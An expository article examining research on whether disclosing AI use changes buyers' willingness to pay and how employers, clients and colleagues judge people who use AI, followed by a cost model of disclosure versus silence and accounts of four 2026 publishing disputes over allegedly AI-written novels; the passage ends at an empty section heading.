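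This is good evidence that people's stated preference for human work doesn't always affect what they spend. It is weaker evidence about whether they would buy an AI-written book they hadn't started, because someone halfway through a story may want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it.

Some research finds that disclosing AI use lowers what people are willing to pay. In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) tested pop and electronic dance songs, some human-made and some AI-generated, and told only some listeners which were which. On average, listeners said they were more likely to replay the AI songs than the human ones. Disclosing that a song was AI-generated lowered both their wish to hear it again and the amount they were willing to pay. This is the best evidence that people would pay more for human work, but the summary omits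 the size of the drop and whether anyone actually had to pay.

The type of work probably matters too. The drop came mainly from pop listeners, and in an earlier experiment with dance music alone, Friedrichsen and colleagues found no penalty for disclosure. Pop songs usually have a singer who seems to be telling you about their life, whereas dance musicians have openly used machines for decades. A minute of a falling-blocks game is even less personal. Buyers want it to be fun, and they can judge that by playing it.

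Buyers of the games also knew a human designer only as "another participant". Conlon and Schwardmann accept that familiarity between buyers and makers might bring out a preference that a label alone doesn't. People who follow the illustrator and remember the fox she drew when her dog died have that familiarity.

The experiment's main limitation is that the human designers had used AI. Buyers compared a person working with AI against AI working alone, and none saw a game presented as made without AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the illustrator would earn by saying "I drew all of this by hand". She can conclude only that "I designed this with AI" may earn no more than "AI designed this", at least for cheap games.

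The way people compare works may also affect the results. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated Art* (2025), 250 people rated pictures on a scale and another 102 chose between pairs. The two methods gave conflicting results, and the preference for human art appeared when people had to choose. Choosing between pairs is closer to what someone does when browsing a print shop.

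Selling something people can keep would be a better test for illustrators than selling a minute's play. Lane, Pickard and Walker ran a laboratory auction of pictures and stated the result in the title of their 2025 paper, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a larger online auction, predicts that people will bid less for AI work than for human work. Each bidder gets £12 to spend on either small art prints or haiku mugs. The highest bidder in a group of four wins and pays the second-highest bid, so it again makes sense to bid what the item is worth to you. With about 252 people in each experimental group, the auction should usually detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. But the plan excludes signed pictures and works the researchers recognise as famous, so it too leaves out any attachment to a particular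 artist.

### What can a human-made claim earn?

No experiment described so far has tested whether people who know the illustrator's work would buy a picture she says she drew entirely by hand, which is the case that matters most to her. Any answer has to be pieced together from less direct evidence.

Claiming that a work is human-made will probably earn little when buyers want the work for what it does and don't care who made it. This would cover casual games, background music and stock pictures in company newsletters. The games tested come closest to these cases, and disclosing who designed them made no clear difference to what buyers would pay. Friedrichsen and colleagues found that disclosure lowered what listeners would pay for songs, but mainly among pop listeners.

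Learning that AI made a work is more likely to lower its value to buyers when they want something that a particular person expressed or did, such as a song by a singer they follow or a portrait of their child. People rate a work as less meaningful and authentic when they learn that AI made it, and in these cases meaning and authenticity are much of what the buyer is paying for. Disclosure may also lower a work's value most when people already love it and have assumed that a person made it. Chen and colleagues propose testing this, but they have no data on purchases.

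Scarcity may add to the premium for human-made work. Imas and Madarász (2024) found in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* that people will pay more for a good when others are barred from getting it. According to a summary of Alex Imas's essay *What Will Be Scarce?*, research by Imas and Mandel found that exclusivity added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to that of AI-generated art. On those figures, the illustrator would gain more from calling a single original drawing human-made than from saying the same of an unlimited run of posters.

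Collectors sometimes pay well for work they know AI helped make. According to Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, a sale of AI-generated art at Christie's in early 2025 raised more than $700,000 and beat its estimates, despite protests from over 6,000 artists. It was the first sale of its kind, which may have attracted buyers who wanted to own something historic. The auction house presented the works as evidence of human agency, so it was also selling the artists' part in them.

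A real premium for human work may still not make it sell better than AI work. Listeners in Friedrichsen and colleagues' study liked the AI songs more before they knew what they were, and the AI-designed games still led by 6 cents after disclosure. If buyers would pay £12 for an AI-generated print and £10 for an illustrator's print on looks alone, a 10% premium for human work would raise the illustrator's price only to £11.

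The publisher, by contrast, is buying the fox illustration to sell to parents. Even if it loves hand-drawn foxes, it may not pay extra for one unless it expects "illustrated by hand" on the cover to sell more books.

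## What do employers, colleagues and clients infer from AI use?

A publisher that won't pay extra for a hand-drawn fox still wants to know how able and hard-working the illustrator is when it decides whether to offer her another book. Managers and colleagues judge each other on the same qualities, often with less evidence than thirty pictures. Most experiments find that they think less of people who use AI, but this depends a lot on the job and on whether the person judging uses AI too.

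### Colleagues who use AI

Jessica Reif, a doctoral student at Duke University, began studying how people judge AI users after employees at several organisations said they hesitated to use AI because of how it would look rather than what it produced. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with 4,439 participants, that tested whether these fears had any basis.

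In the first study Dolan recounts in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025), 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to find them lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used.

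Their expectations were about right. In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source such as a colleague, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than the other two groups. Employees who get help from a colleague also do less of the work themselves, so the lower ratings for AI users can't be due only to their having had help.

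An earlier poster on the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, suggests that AI reduces the effort and ability a task requires, so observers can no longer tell whether the employee made an effort or has the ability. That explains why AI users get less credit for a good result, but not why a colleague's help, which creates the same doubt, does less harm to an employee's reputation.

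In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then played hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their candidate had done on the task. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to pick daily users. Because their pay was at stake, the non-users seem to have believed that candidates who didn't use AI had done better, rather than just disapproving of AI use. Checking whether they were right would require comparing the scores of the two groups of candidates.

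In the fourth experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used conventional tools such as Microsoft Office. Participants who didn't use AI were more likely to see the AI users as lazy, and therefore as a poorer fit, especially for the manual task. AI users faced no penalty for the digital task and seemed slightly better suited to it.

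*Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, reports that the bias against colleagues who use AI disappears among people who use it frequently themselves. Schilke and Reimann, however, found that trust fell just as much among frequent users as among others. Both results could be right, because the experiments measured different things. Someone who uses AI every day knows that getting a good result can take work, so they may not think a colleague lazy for using it, but they may still wonder whether a thank-you message written with AI is sincere.

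Participants in Reif and colleagues' experiments judged AI users they didn't know from a brief description. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for an employee with a long-standing reputation for hard work, which the experiments couldn't test. There is some evidence that the judgment affects how people behave at work, not only how they answer questionnaires. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026) reports that coworkers are less inclined to help a colleague they come to see as dependent on AI.

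Patients make similar inferences about doctors. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Saying they never used AI may have raised the second group's ratings and widened this gap, but the reported comparisons can't test this because none includes a doctor who didn't mention AI.

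### The same code, a lower opinion of its author

People who read only a description of office work have to guess how good the work was. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that avoided this problem by asking 1,026 software engineers to review the same short piece of Python code. Another engineer had supposedly written it, either alone or with AI. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average.

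Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, gives the detailed results. Competence ratings, on an 11-point scale, averaged 6.80 when the author had supposedly worked alone and 6.18 when the author had used AI. The fall varied with who was judging whom:

| Reviewers | Author | Fall in competence rating when the author used AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.62 |
| All | Men | 0.41 |
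| All | Women | 0.83 |
| Those who had not adopted AI | All | 0.90 |
| Men who had not adopted AI | Women | 1.79 |

Reviewers who had adopted AI themselves showed no significant change.

Reviewers rated the code about equally good whether or not they were told its author had used AI, with average quality ratings of 7.02 and 6.90. LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) reports that they marked the code down by 9%, but that reduction was in their rating of the author's ability. Similarly, a publisher might like an illustrator's drawing of a fox but no longer feel sure that the illustrator could draw forests.

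A reviewer can reasonably be less confident in an engineer's ability when good code was written with AI. Suppose half of all engineers are strong. Working alone, 90% of strong engineers and 30% of weak ones would write good code. With AI, 95% of strong engineers and 80% of weak ones would. A reviewer who sees good code should then think it 75% likely that the author is strong if the author worked alone, but only 54% likely if the author used AI. The estimate drops even if the reviewer has nothing against AI, because good code is weaker evidence of ability when more weak engineers can produce it.

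Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, defended the reviewers in LeadDev. He said he would think more highly of a colleague who found an elegant proof alone than of one who got it from an AI model, "since almost anyone can do that". He also thought an engineer who used AI was less likely to understand the code fully. Whether that second reason holds depends on the engineer and the tool. He gave it in August 2025, partly because models then struggled with large projects.

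In the example, though, the reviewer still rates the engineer who used AI slightly above one whose work they have never seen, who would have a 50% chance of being strong. A reviewer who puts the AI user's chance below 50% must also believe that weak engineers are more likely to use AI. Non-adopters may well believe this. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told LeadDev that engineers can have good reasons to avoid AI tools, such as rare but serious mistakes or the fear of losing their own skills. Someone who avoids the tools for those reasons could reasonably question the judgment of a colleague who uses them. Adopters have seen how much checking the output needs, so they may give other users more credit. They may also be protecting their own reputations.

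### Do women and older workers lose more?

Besiroglu's argument doesn't explain why the author's gender should matter. Reviewers credited women with 35% of the AI-assisted code and men with 40% for identical code. Even after the researchers allowed for this difference, they found a gender gap in competence ratings.

The penalty in the table is 0.42 points larger for women than for men, but chance could account for the whole difference, because a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from −0.06 to 0.90. Phyliss Jia Gai, one of the researchers, says in HR Reporter's *Competence penalty* that men faced no penalty, but the figures in the table suggest that they faced a smaller one. Men who had not adopted AI made the harshest judgments, which is a more striking result, though it comes from only part of the sample.

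Acar and colleagues also say the penalty was harsher for older workers. But according to Çıtak's description, the experiment varied the author's gender and use of AI, not the author's age. The evidence on age comes from usage records at the same company, where "older" meant 32 or over, and from a separate survey of 919 engineers. The survey measured how much engineers worried that their manager would think less of them for using AI for coding, not how reviewers treated them. Older engineers were slightly more worried (1.96 on a seven-point scale, against 1.77 for younger ones).

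Results from other experiments differ on whether gender matters. Reif and colleagues varied the age, gender and occupation of their invented employees across 384 descriptions, and the penalty appeared whatever the combination. The doctors' gender and other characteristics made little difference to patients either. But in a test reported in *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026), about 1,000 British adults judged the same AI-assisted CV under the name Emily Clarke or James Clarke. Reviewers were 22% more likely to question whether they could trust Emily, and 76% rated her CV as strong, compared with 97% for his. Everyone knew that AI had helped with the CV, so the test can't show whether Emily would have faced much of the same doubt without it.

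Fear of the penalty can change behaviour even if few reviewers would impose it. The company in the code study installed its AI coding assistant on every engineer's computer and promoted it for a year. By then, 43% of the men and 31% of the women had tried it. In the survey, 61% of engineers who expected little harm to their reputation had adopted AI, compared with 33% of those who expected a lot. The worried engineers may have avoided AI for other reasons, but the link remained when the researchers controlled for how hard engineers thought it was to learn and how much they enjoyed coding.

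### What AI did to job applications

Unlike the engineers in the experiment, employers usually don't know whether an applicant has used AI, so they have to decide how much they can still infer from a good application. Some of the best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs by sending a price and a written proposal.

Before language models, a proposal tailored to a particular job was a credible signal to employers because it took effort to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert measured how closely freelancers' proposals for coding jobs matched the job posts. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped a freelancer as much as cutting their price by $26, in a sample where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since freelancers who wrote more tailored proposals had spent more time on them and were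 more likely to complete the job.

After language models spread, employers on a freelancing site became much less willing to pay extra for freelancers who tailored their proposals to the job. Tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired freelancer would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

To see how losing this signal affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market based on Spence's and fitted it to data from before language models. They then simulated the same market with no signal in the writing, where freelancers chose only a price and employers saw only that price and the freelancer's profile. In the simulation, the most able fifth of freelancers won jobs 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth won them 14% more often.

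The most able freelancers lose out partly because profiles are a poor substitute for other evidence of ability. Reputation and other visible characteristics accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Able freelancers also tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they could be doing other work, so they struggle when employers have little besides price to judge them by.

These percentages come from a simulation, not from observed hiring after ChatGPT appeared. It assumes that writing carries no information and that employers find nothing to replace it. Real employers can ask applicants questions, and an applicant who understands the job may still write something that a generated proposal would lack.

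*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines how employers on the same site behaved. In April 2023 the site gave paying members a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter with one click, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Using the tool made a letter about 1.3 standard deviations more tailored. Freelancers who had written generic letters before improved most, so the gap between good and bad letters narrowed.

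Across more than 5 million letters, the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback from the employer fell by 52% after the site launched its tool. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the tool may not account for all of the fall. Employers who had recently hired on the site discounted tailoring more than inexperienced ones did. They also discounted it in letters written without the tool, so freelancers who wrote their own letters lost much of the benefit of tailoring them.

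Employers relied more on evidence that was harder to fake. The correlation between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which depends on past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%. That helps established freelancers and hurts newcomers. An illustrator with a fine portfolio but no past clients would be worse off, even if she had never used AI.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. This is compatible with the simulation, which predicted only a 1.5% fall in hiring and a 5% fall in wages. The simulation's large effects were on who got the work, which market totals don't show. The tool also wrote only about 17% of the letters, so the real market was far from the simulated one, in which writing gave employers no useful evidence.

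*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* tested the readers of applications more directly. According to Siddiq and Zhang's summary of the experiment in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026), AI made cover letters by people with high and low expertise look more alike, and evaluators screened them less accurately.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments on how recruiters respond when they learn about AI use. Language models improved applicants' cover letters, especially the weaker ones, but this didn't lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants had used language models, they valued high-quality human-written letters more. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, employers who couldn't tell which letters were written with AI discounted all of them. Disclosure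 by applicants who use AI could therefore benefit those who don't, provided that recruiters can believe that the other applicants didn't use it.

### When skill itself seems to matter less

Employers may also care less about an applicant's skill because they think AI will make up for what the applicant lacks. Siddiq and Zhang looked for this on Upwork, another freelance website, using 2.26 million contracts that 49,610 workers completed between January 2021 and March 2026. They estimated how well two things predicted which workers clients hired: the workers' hourly rates and all the signs of skill in their profiles, including education, work history and reviews.

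After the release of ChatGPT, evidence of skill became about 7.8% less important and price about 1.1% more important in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, relative to kinds with no exposure. These changes were modest but grew through the end of the period. Clients in the more exposed fields also shifted towards cheaper workers.

This would be a worse problem for skilled workers than the one on Freelancer.com. If employers still want ability but can't recognise it in a cover letter, an able applicant can try to show it another way, but better evidence won't help much if employers think any worker with AI will do. Siddiq and Zhang find this second explanation plausible, but they can't see what clients were thinking. They also had no access to workers' proposals, and took most of the profile information from a single date in March 2026, long after many of the hiring decisions.

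Some employers still try to judge the person applying. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) describes a survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. More than half had added an interview with a human. These interviews take time, so presumably the employers still think the person matters.

### What clients want to know

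Once a freelancer has the job, the client can ask about AI use. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* compared freelancers' and clients' views through interviews with 41 freelancers, followed by surveys of 100 freelancers and 145 clients. The most common policy among the interviewees was to disclose AI use only when a client asked. One reason is that freelancers think clients already know. Nearly two-thirds believed that clients could usually recognise AI use from the work itself, and one took a client's silence as "a silent 'yes'". Clients were less sure, rating their confidence in recognising AI use at 3.11 out of 5, barely above the midpoint.

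A freelancer and a client can misunderstand each other without either of them lying. The freelancer may deliver AI-assisted work believing that the client has noticed the AI use and doesn't mind, while the client believes that a person did all the work.

About 26% of clients also expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. The researchers' conclusion that clients prefer proactive disclosure is too strong, because another 41% of clients thought disclosure unnecessary and the remaining third presumably wanted an answer only if they asked. Freelancers have no easy way of knowing which clients they will disappoint by saying nothing.

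Even a client who gives permission may be thinking of something different. Many clients allow AI for "minor" tasks, and the two sides don't agree on which tasks those are:

| Task | Freelancers tend to see AI use as | Clients tend to see it as |
|---|---|---|
| Writing emails | Minor | Major if the emails go to customers or employers |
| Research | Minor if it only gives them feedback on their own work | Major if it contributes to an important deliverable |
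| Analysing data | Minor unless the data are sensitive | Major if analysis is central to the job |
| Coming up with ideas | Often minor, for early brainstorming or final touches | Major |
| Proofreading and summarising | Minor | Minor |

Freelancers seem to judge AI use by how much of their labour it replaces, while clients seem to judge it by how much it contributes to what they are paying for. An illustrator who asks AI for ten layouts and then draws one by hand may honestly tell the publisher that her use of AI was minor. The publisher hired her partly for her sense of composition, so it might feel misled if it later learned the details.

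Written policies cleared up only some of this confusion. When another 100 freelancers read clients' AI policies, they thought restrictive policies allowed more AI use than clients intended and permissive ones allowed less. If a policy allowed AI for some tasks, most clients saw no need for disclosure, but about half of the freelancers thought they should volunteer it. Clients who banned AI expected freelancers to admit any breach, but freelancers often thought it better to keep quiet because an admission would only confirm that they had broken the rule. Freelancers are therefore likely to disclose permitted AI use more often than banned use.

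People in other kinds of work also adjust what they say about AI use to suit their audience. Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) described situations in which people would tell colleagues but not clients. Some feared that others would assume they had handed the task over to AI instead of supervising it. One said AI had helped clarify their thinking and they were proud of the result, but they would still be careful about mentioning AI because of the stigma.

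### When does saying so help?

In the freelance study, 81% of clients encouraged AI use in some form, including 39% who wanted freelancers to use AI as much as possible and 5% who wanted it to automate the work completely. Another 14% discouraged it entirely. An illustrator who assumed that these clients all shared the worst fears of a children's publisher would be wrong about most of them, though few were buying illustrations.

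The company in the code study spent a year promoting its assistant, yet engineers there still thought less of colleagues who used AI. In 2026 Atlassian published its own research on this mismatch. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells workplace software with AI features, though its main finding does not make its products look good. It asked 961 American office workers to judge a colleague from an email summarising a business proposal. All participants saw the same email, but some also saw a note saying that the colleague had used AI.

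Those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. They also found the colleague less principled, so any credit they gave for being honest about AI didn't outweigh their disapproval. The company also says they rated the colleague "10x lazier", which is hard to interpret without the underlying figures, because a rise from 2% to 20% and one from 9% to 90% are both tenfold.

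The reason the colleague gave for using AI made some difference. When the note said that AI had saved the colleague time, 43% of participants would have recommended them, compared with 51% when it said that AI had helped to support the team and the client. Both figures were well below the one for a colleague who hadn't mentioned AI.

The penalty for seeming lazy almost disappeared among participants who said their own workplace celebrated AI use. They also rated a colleague who disclosed AI use as more efficient than one who said nothing. Atlassian concludes that culture is the real solution, but it didn't assign people to workplaces at random. People who like AI may choose employers that celebrate it, or may be more likely to describe their employer that way. Persuading a sceptical team to celebrate AI might therefore change its opinions of colleagues who disclose AI use much less than these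 results suggest.

Reif and colleagues similarly found that AI users did slightly better than others when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, and that managers who used AI often were more likely to hire them. Disclosure is most likely to help a candidate when the employer uses AI, the task suits it, and speed matters more than the skill that AI replaces. The illustrator might therefore gain more from mentioning AI to an advertising agency that needs sixty backgrounds by Friday than to an editor who paints as a hobby.

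Participants in these experiments learned that a candidate or colleague *used* AI, which anyone can do. None of the experiments tested an application that lists skill with AI as a qualification. An employer who wants AI skill needs to know whether the candidate gets better results with AI than other people would, and "I use AI every day" is poor evidence of that.

Employers who want AI skill also have less reason to believe candidates who claim it. When the illustrator writes "I used AI for the backgrounds", the statement is credible if it counts against her. But the advertising agency would count it in her favor, so illustrators who have barely used an image generator have a reason to write it too. The agency would learn more by paying her to produce three backgrounds in an afternoon.

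## Is it safer to say nothing?

The advertising agency might hire the illustrator because she uses AI, but many publishers would think less of her for it. She could leave the caption off the fox and hope that nobody finds out. Suppose disclosure costs her *D*. Exposure costs a larger amount, *E*, and has probability *p*. Silence costs her nothing if nobody finds out, so on average it costs *p* × *E*. It is cheaper than disclosure when

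*p* × *E* < *D*, or equivalently *p* < *D* / *E*.

As an invented example, say a worker loses 10 points of trust if she discloses her AI use, and 15 if she stays silent and is exposed. If the probability of exposure, *p*, is one half, she loses an average of 7.5 points by staying silent, so silence is the better choice. It remains better until *p* reaches two thirds.

Whether silence is safer depends heavily on how much worse exposure is than disclosure. If exposure is only a tenth worse, silence is safer until exposure is 91% likely, but if it is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure damages trust more than disclosure, which supports the assumption that the harm from exposure (*E*) is larger than the harm from disclosure (*D*). Their finding can't be used to estimate the ratio for a working illustrator, because trust ratings of a stranger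 don't convert into lost commissions.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the fox as her only picture. Suppose each book she illustrates has a one in ten chance of exposure. After 11 books, the chance that at least one has been exposed is 69%, which is above the two-thirds threshold. If disclosure harms her most the first time, when people revise their opinion of her, silence can be a mistake over a career even if it made sense for one book. Exposure over one book also leads people to re-examine the others, so *E* grows as she publishes more books. Her old work can also be tested with later software.

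Contracts can require makers to disclose AI use, as Hachette's do for authors. Lying about AI use under such a contract is worse than leaving it out of a caption, and the maker may also have to return the money.

The formula also leaves out conscience. If hiding her AI use would bother the illustrator as much as a loss of 3, silence is the better choice only when *p* × 15 + 3 is below 10, and the threshold drops from 67% to 47%. Some people would be bothered so much that silence wouldn't be worthwhile at any value of *p*.

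Hiding AI use also harms other people, though a purely self-interested illustrator has no reason to count that harm. The publisher may pay for a skill it isn't getting. Illustrators who draw everything by hand lose too, because each hidden use of AI gives buyers another reason to doubt unlabelled work.

### Telling before somebody else does

Lawyers have long advised clients to reveal damaging facts before the other side can, a tactic called stealing thunder. In 1993 the psychologists Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it with mock jurors, who read or heard one of several versions of a trial. A damaging fact never came up in one version, the opposing lawyer revealed it in another, and the side it damaged revealed it first in a third. The fact did less harm when that side revealed it first than when the opposing lawyer did, apparently because jurors then found that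 side more credible.

This fits Schilke and Reimann's result, but it doesn't show that the illustrator should confess. A lawyer who steals thunder expects the other side to raise the matter anyway, so *p* is close to 1. With the invented values, confessing is then better because it loses 10 instead of 15. But the illustrator's working files are on her own computer, and perhaps nobody will ever ask about them. She has to compare confessing with the version of the trial in which the damaging fact never came up, as well as with the one in which the opponent revealed it. Confessing first can therefore be better than being exposed and still be a worse choice than saying nothing.

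The benefit of confessing first also depends on people not seeing it as a tactic. In 2003 Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams found that "stealing thunder", or revealing damaging information before the other side does, stopped working when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to jurors. An illustrator who discloses her use of AI the morning after a commenter asks about the trees in her picture might get similarly little credit, though nobody seems to have tested that.

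### Four disputed books

Book publishing had several public disputes over AI use in 2026. The four authors below all deny that they used AI to write their books, and nobody has publicly proved otherwise. The cases therefore can't show how much an admission would have harmed them, but they do show how much harm suspicion can do.

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and Hachette released it in Britain that November. Some readers claimed AI had written it. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) lists their reasons, including an adjective before almost every noun, constant similes and descriptions in lists of three. Max Spero, founder of the detection company Pangram, ran a test that suggested AI had generated 78% of the text, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. The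 New York Times did its own analysis with several detection tools and published the allegations in March 2026. Hachette then cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies.

Ballard denies the allegations. In Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated*, she says that a person she hired to edit the self-published version used AI, and that she is pursuing legal action. Hachette told the Times it had conducted a long review, but it has not said definitively how the book was written. If Ballard's account is true, the software could be right about the text even though the accusation against her is false. She also couldn't have disclosed AI use she didn't know about.

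The story may have started with Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Unpublished's *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year* (2026) reports that its journalist first heard about *Shy Girl* from a Pangram account executive and then took the story to the Times. Such publicity is good for a detection company, though that doesn't make the 78% figure wrong.

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas, lost much more money. Fourteen publishers bid for his crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and Minotaur won. The SmarterArticles blog post *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) puts the winning offer at $2.4 million for two books, while Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) notes that other reports range from $2 million to $4 million. An editor then accused Falade of using AI to write parts of the novel, according to KWBU's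 *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026).

Falade's agents at Europa Content asked him about AI before the auction, found his explanation credible and ran no detection software. When an editor raised questions, they asked him again, and they say that parts of his account changed. They withdrew the book on 29 July. The Currency's *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos* reports that they said they couldn't verify that he had written all of it.

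Falade says the story, characters, structure and voice are his own, and that he has dated drafts, notes and WhatsApp messages to show it. He acknowledges running an open-source AI model on his own computer for research, including on the chemistry of getting rid of a body. He told reporters that the agency dropped him within six hours of the rumours starting, according to Film Stories' *The book deal*. He also sees an assumption that a Black writer whose work attracts this much attention can't have written it himself.

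Some of the evidence against him is poor. Falade says a journalist ran the manuscript through detection software without his consent, and the report listed 46 em dashes and 18 phrases of the form "not X, but Y". If the novel is 80,000 words long, that is about one em dash every six pages, and plenty of human novelists use more. Nobody has shown that AI wrote any of the prose, and it isn't clear which parts of his account changed. But if the agents' version is accurate, the inconsistency did more damage than anything in the text. A writer who lists every use of AI at the outset, including harmless research, has less of his account to revise later.

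The third dispute concerns Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian poet who was accused of using AI after his novel *C'était ça ou mourir* (*It Was That or Die*) reached the longlist for the Prix Goncourt, a leading French literary prize. In October the novel dropped out of contention over those accusations and separate claims of plagiarism, and Orélien stopped compiling evidence that he hadn't used AI, according to *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). The article was published by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools and runs a news page about them. Orélien may have thought that no evidence would convince anyone, so his decision to stop isn't a confession.

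His Canadian publisher, Boréal, then ended its relationship with him. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026), an outside analysis had found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files, the information software stores about how a file was made. Boréal said it couldn't establish exactly how AI was used and that there might never be a definitive answer. A marker might show that a file passed through an AI tool, but not whether the tool wrote a chapter or corrected its spelling. The German publisher Rowohlt nonetheless cancelled its 2027 edition, citing undisclosed use of generative AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

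In late November Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent over her novel *Wild Horse Country*. Kathleen Schmidt has reposted the letter in which the agent, Sara O'Keefe, explained the decision to colleagues. O'Keefe had asked Mertens about AI before signing her, and Mertens said categorically that she hadn't used it. Their agreement also banned AI for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe ran portions of the novel through two detectors, made by Grammarly and Winston, and both classed them as human-written. Then a British publisher ran the manuscript through Pangram Pro, which indicated AI-generated text.

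O'Keefe dropped Mertens and began unwinding the book's deals. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) says that these reportedly included a two-book deal with Ullstein in Germany, and that Mertens is taking legal advice. Mertens told O'Keefe that she had used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but no language model for her prose. She had shown O'Keefe 11 drafts and a notebook of plans. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she has since repeated her denial publicly.

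Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged the novel when two other detectors didn't. O'Keefe tested only portions, so any AI text could have been elsewhere. The two detectors could also have missed AI text in those portions, or Pangram could be wrong. O'Keefe's letter gives no percentage and identifies no passages, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

O'Keefe wrote that there was a "significant question-mark" over the novel, which was enough to end the deals. In publishing, *p* is therefore the probability of serious suspicion, which can be much higher than the probability of proof. One reason publishers won't take the risk is copyright. As SmarterArticles explains, American law doesn't protect material that a machine generated without sufficient human authorship, so a publisher that pays $2.4 million for exclusive rights needs to know that a human wrote enough of the book for those rights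 to exist.

### Why would an AI novelist advise silence?

A romance novelist who uses the pen name Coral Hart told the Guardian in November 2026 that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names. She also said she advises other authors not to disclose their AI use. She is open about her own methods in interviews, but that is different from putting a notice on every book.

Her advice makes sense for somebody who works as she does. She averages about 18 novels per name, so no single book matters much. If readers can't connect the names, she loses only one of 21 when she is exposed. Few people are likely to investigate a romance with modest sales, so *p* is probably low too. Mertens, by contrast, had one novel, a debut under her own name, and editors in several countries examined it before they paid. Success makes silence riskier because it attracts more scrutiny and gives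 the author more to lose.

Amazon's self-publishing service requires authors to report AI-generated content when they upload a book. An author can follow Hart's advice to say nothing to readers and still comply with this rule, but one who also misleads Amazon risks losing the account through which all their books sell.

Authors who want an agent sometimes face a very high *D*. In *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?* (2026), the literary agent Kate McKean explains that she asks on her submission form whether the writer used AI, and anyone who clicks yes can't submit. An AI user who answers honestly therefore loses any chance with her, while one who lies loses it only if she becomes suspicious.

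A yes-or-no question about AI use can also catch people who don't think of themselves as AI users. McKean counts asking a chatbot for critical feedback, but not research with ChatGPT or an ordinary spelling check. A novelist who wrote every sentence but asked a chatbot whether chapter four dragged would have to click yes. Many such novelists would probably click no without feeling that they had lied.

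Other agents want more conversation about AI. In Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), Jennifer Weltz blamed the downfall in the *Shy Girl* affair on a lack of communication and transparency. But authors have little reason to start that conversation as long as an admission of AI use can get their submission rejected.

### What can detection software establish?

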